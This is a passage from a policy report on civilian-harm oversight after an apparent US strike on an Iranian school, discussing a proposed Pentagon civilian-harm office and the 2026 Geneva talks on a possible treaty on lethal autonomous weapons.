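Congress had also created a Pentagon office to prevent accidental attacks on civilians (The Public's Radio, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*). Erfan says the department had "gutted" a civilian-protection office before the strike. In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that the reliance on outdated intelligence showed a need for reform and accountability.

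Kelly's bill would establish a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Office under the Secretary. The office would coordinate investigations, oversee how planners take civilian harm into account, and report to Congress. But the bill sets no minimum staff or budget for the office, and the Secretary would choose its head. A Secretary who disliked the office could keep it open with almost no staff. Congress could make that harder by setting a minimum staff size and requiring notice of any cut.

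### The Geneva talks

International rules would not depend on one department's policy, but they are at least two years away. On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They did not decide whether it would be binding, and NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) explains that the rules could be legally binding or optional.

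Activists accused the United States and Russia of blocking stronger language, and ABC News reports that both countries want more freedom to develop autonomous weapons. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had wanted to start negotiating rules immediately. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", but campaigners complained that the mandate had been weakened.

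The campaigners have reason to worry, because the talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified and which takes decisions by consensus. Russia or the United States could therefore block a binding text in 2028 as well. Supporters of a treaty could instead negotiate outside the convention, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but neither Russia nor the United States joined those treaties. Such a treaty on autonomous weapons could bind many armies, but it would not oblige either country to open its logs after a strike unless it joined.
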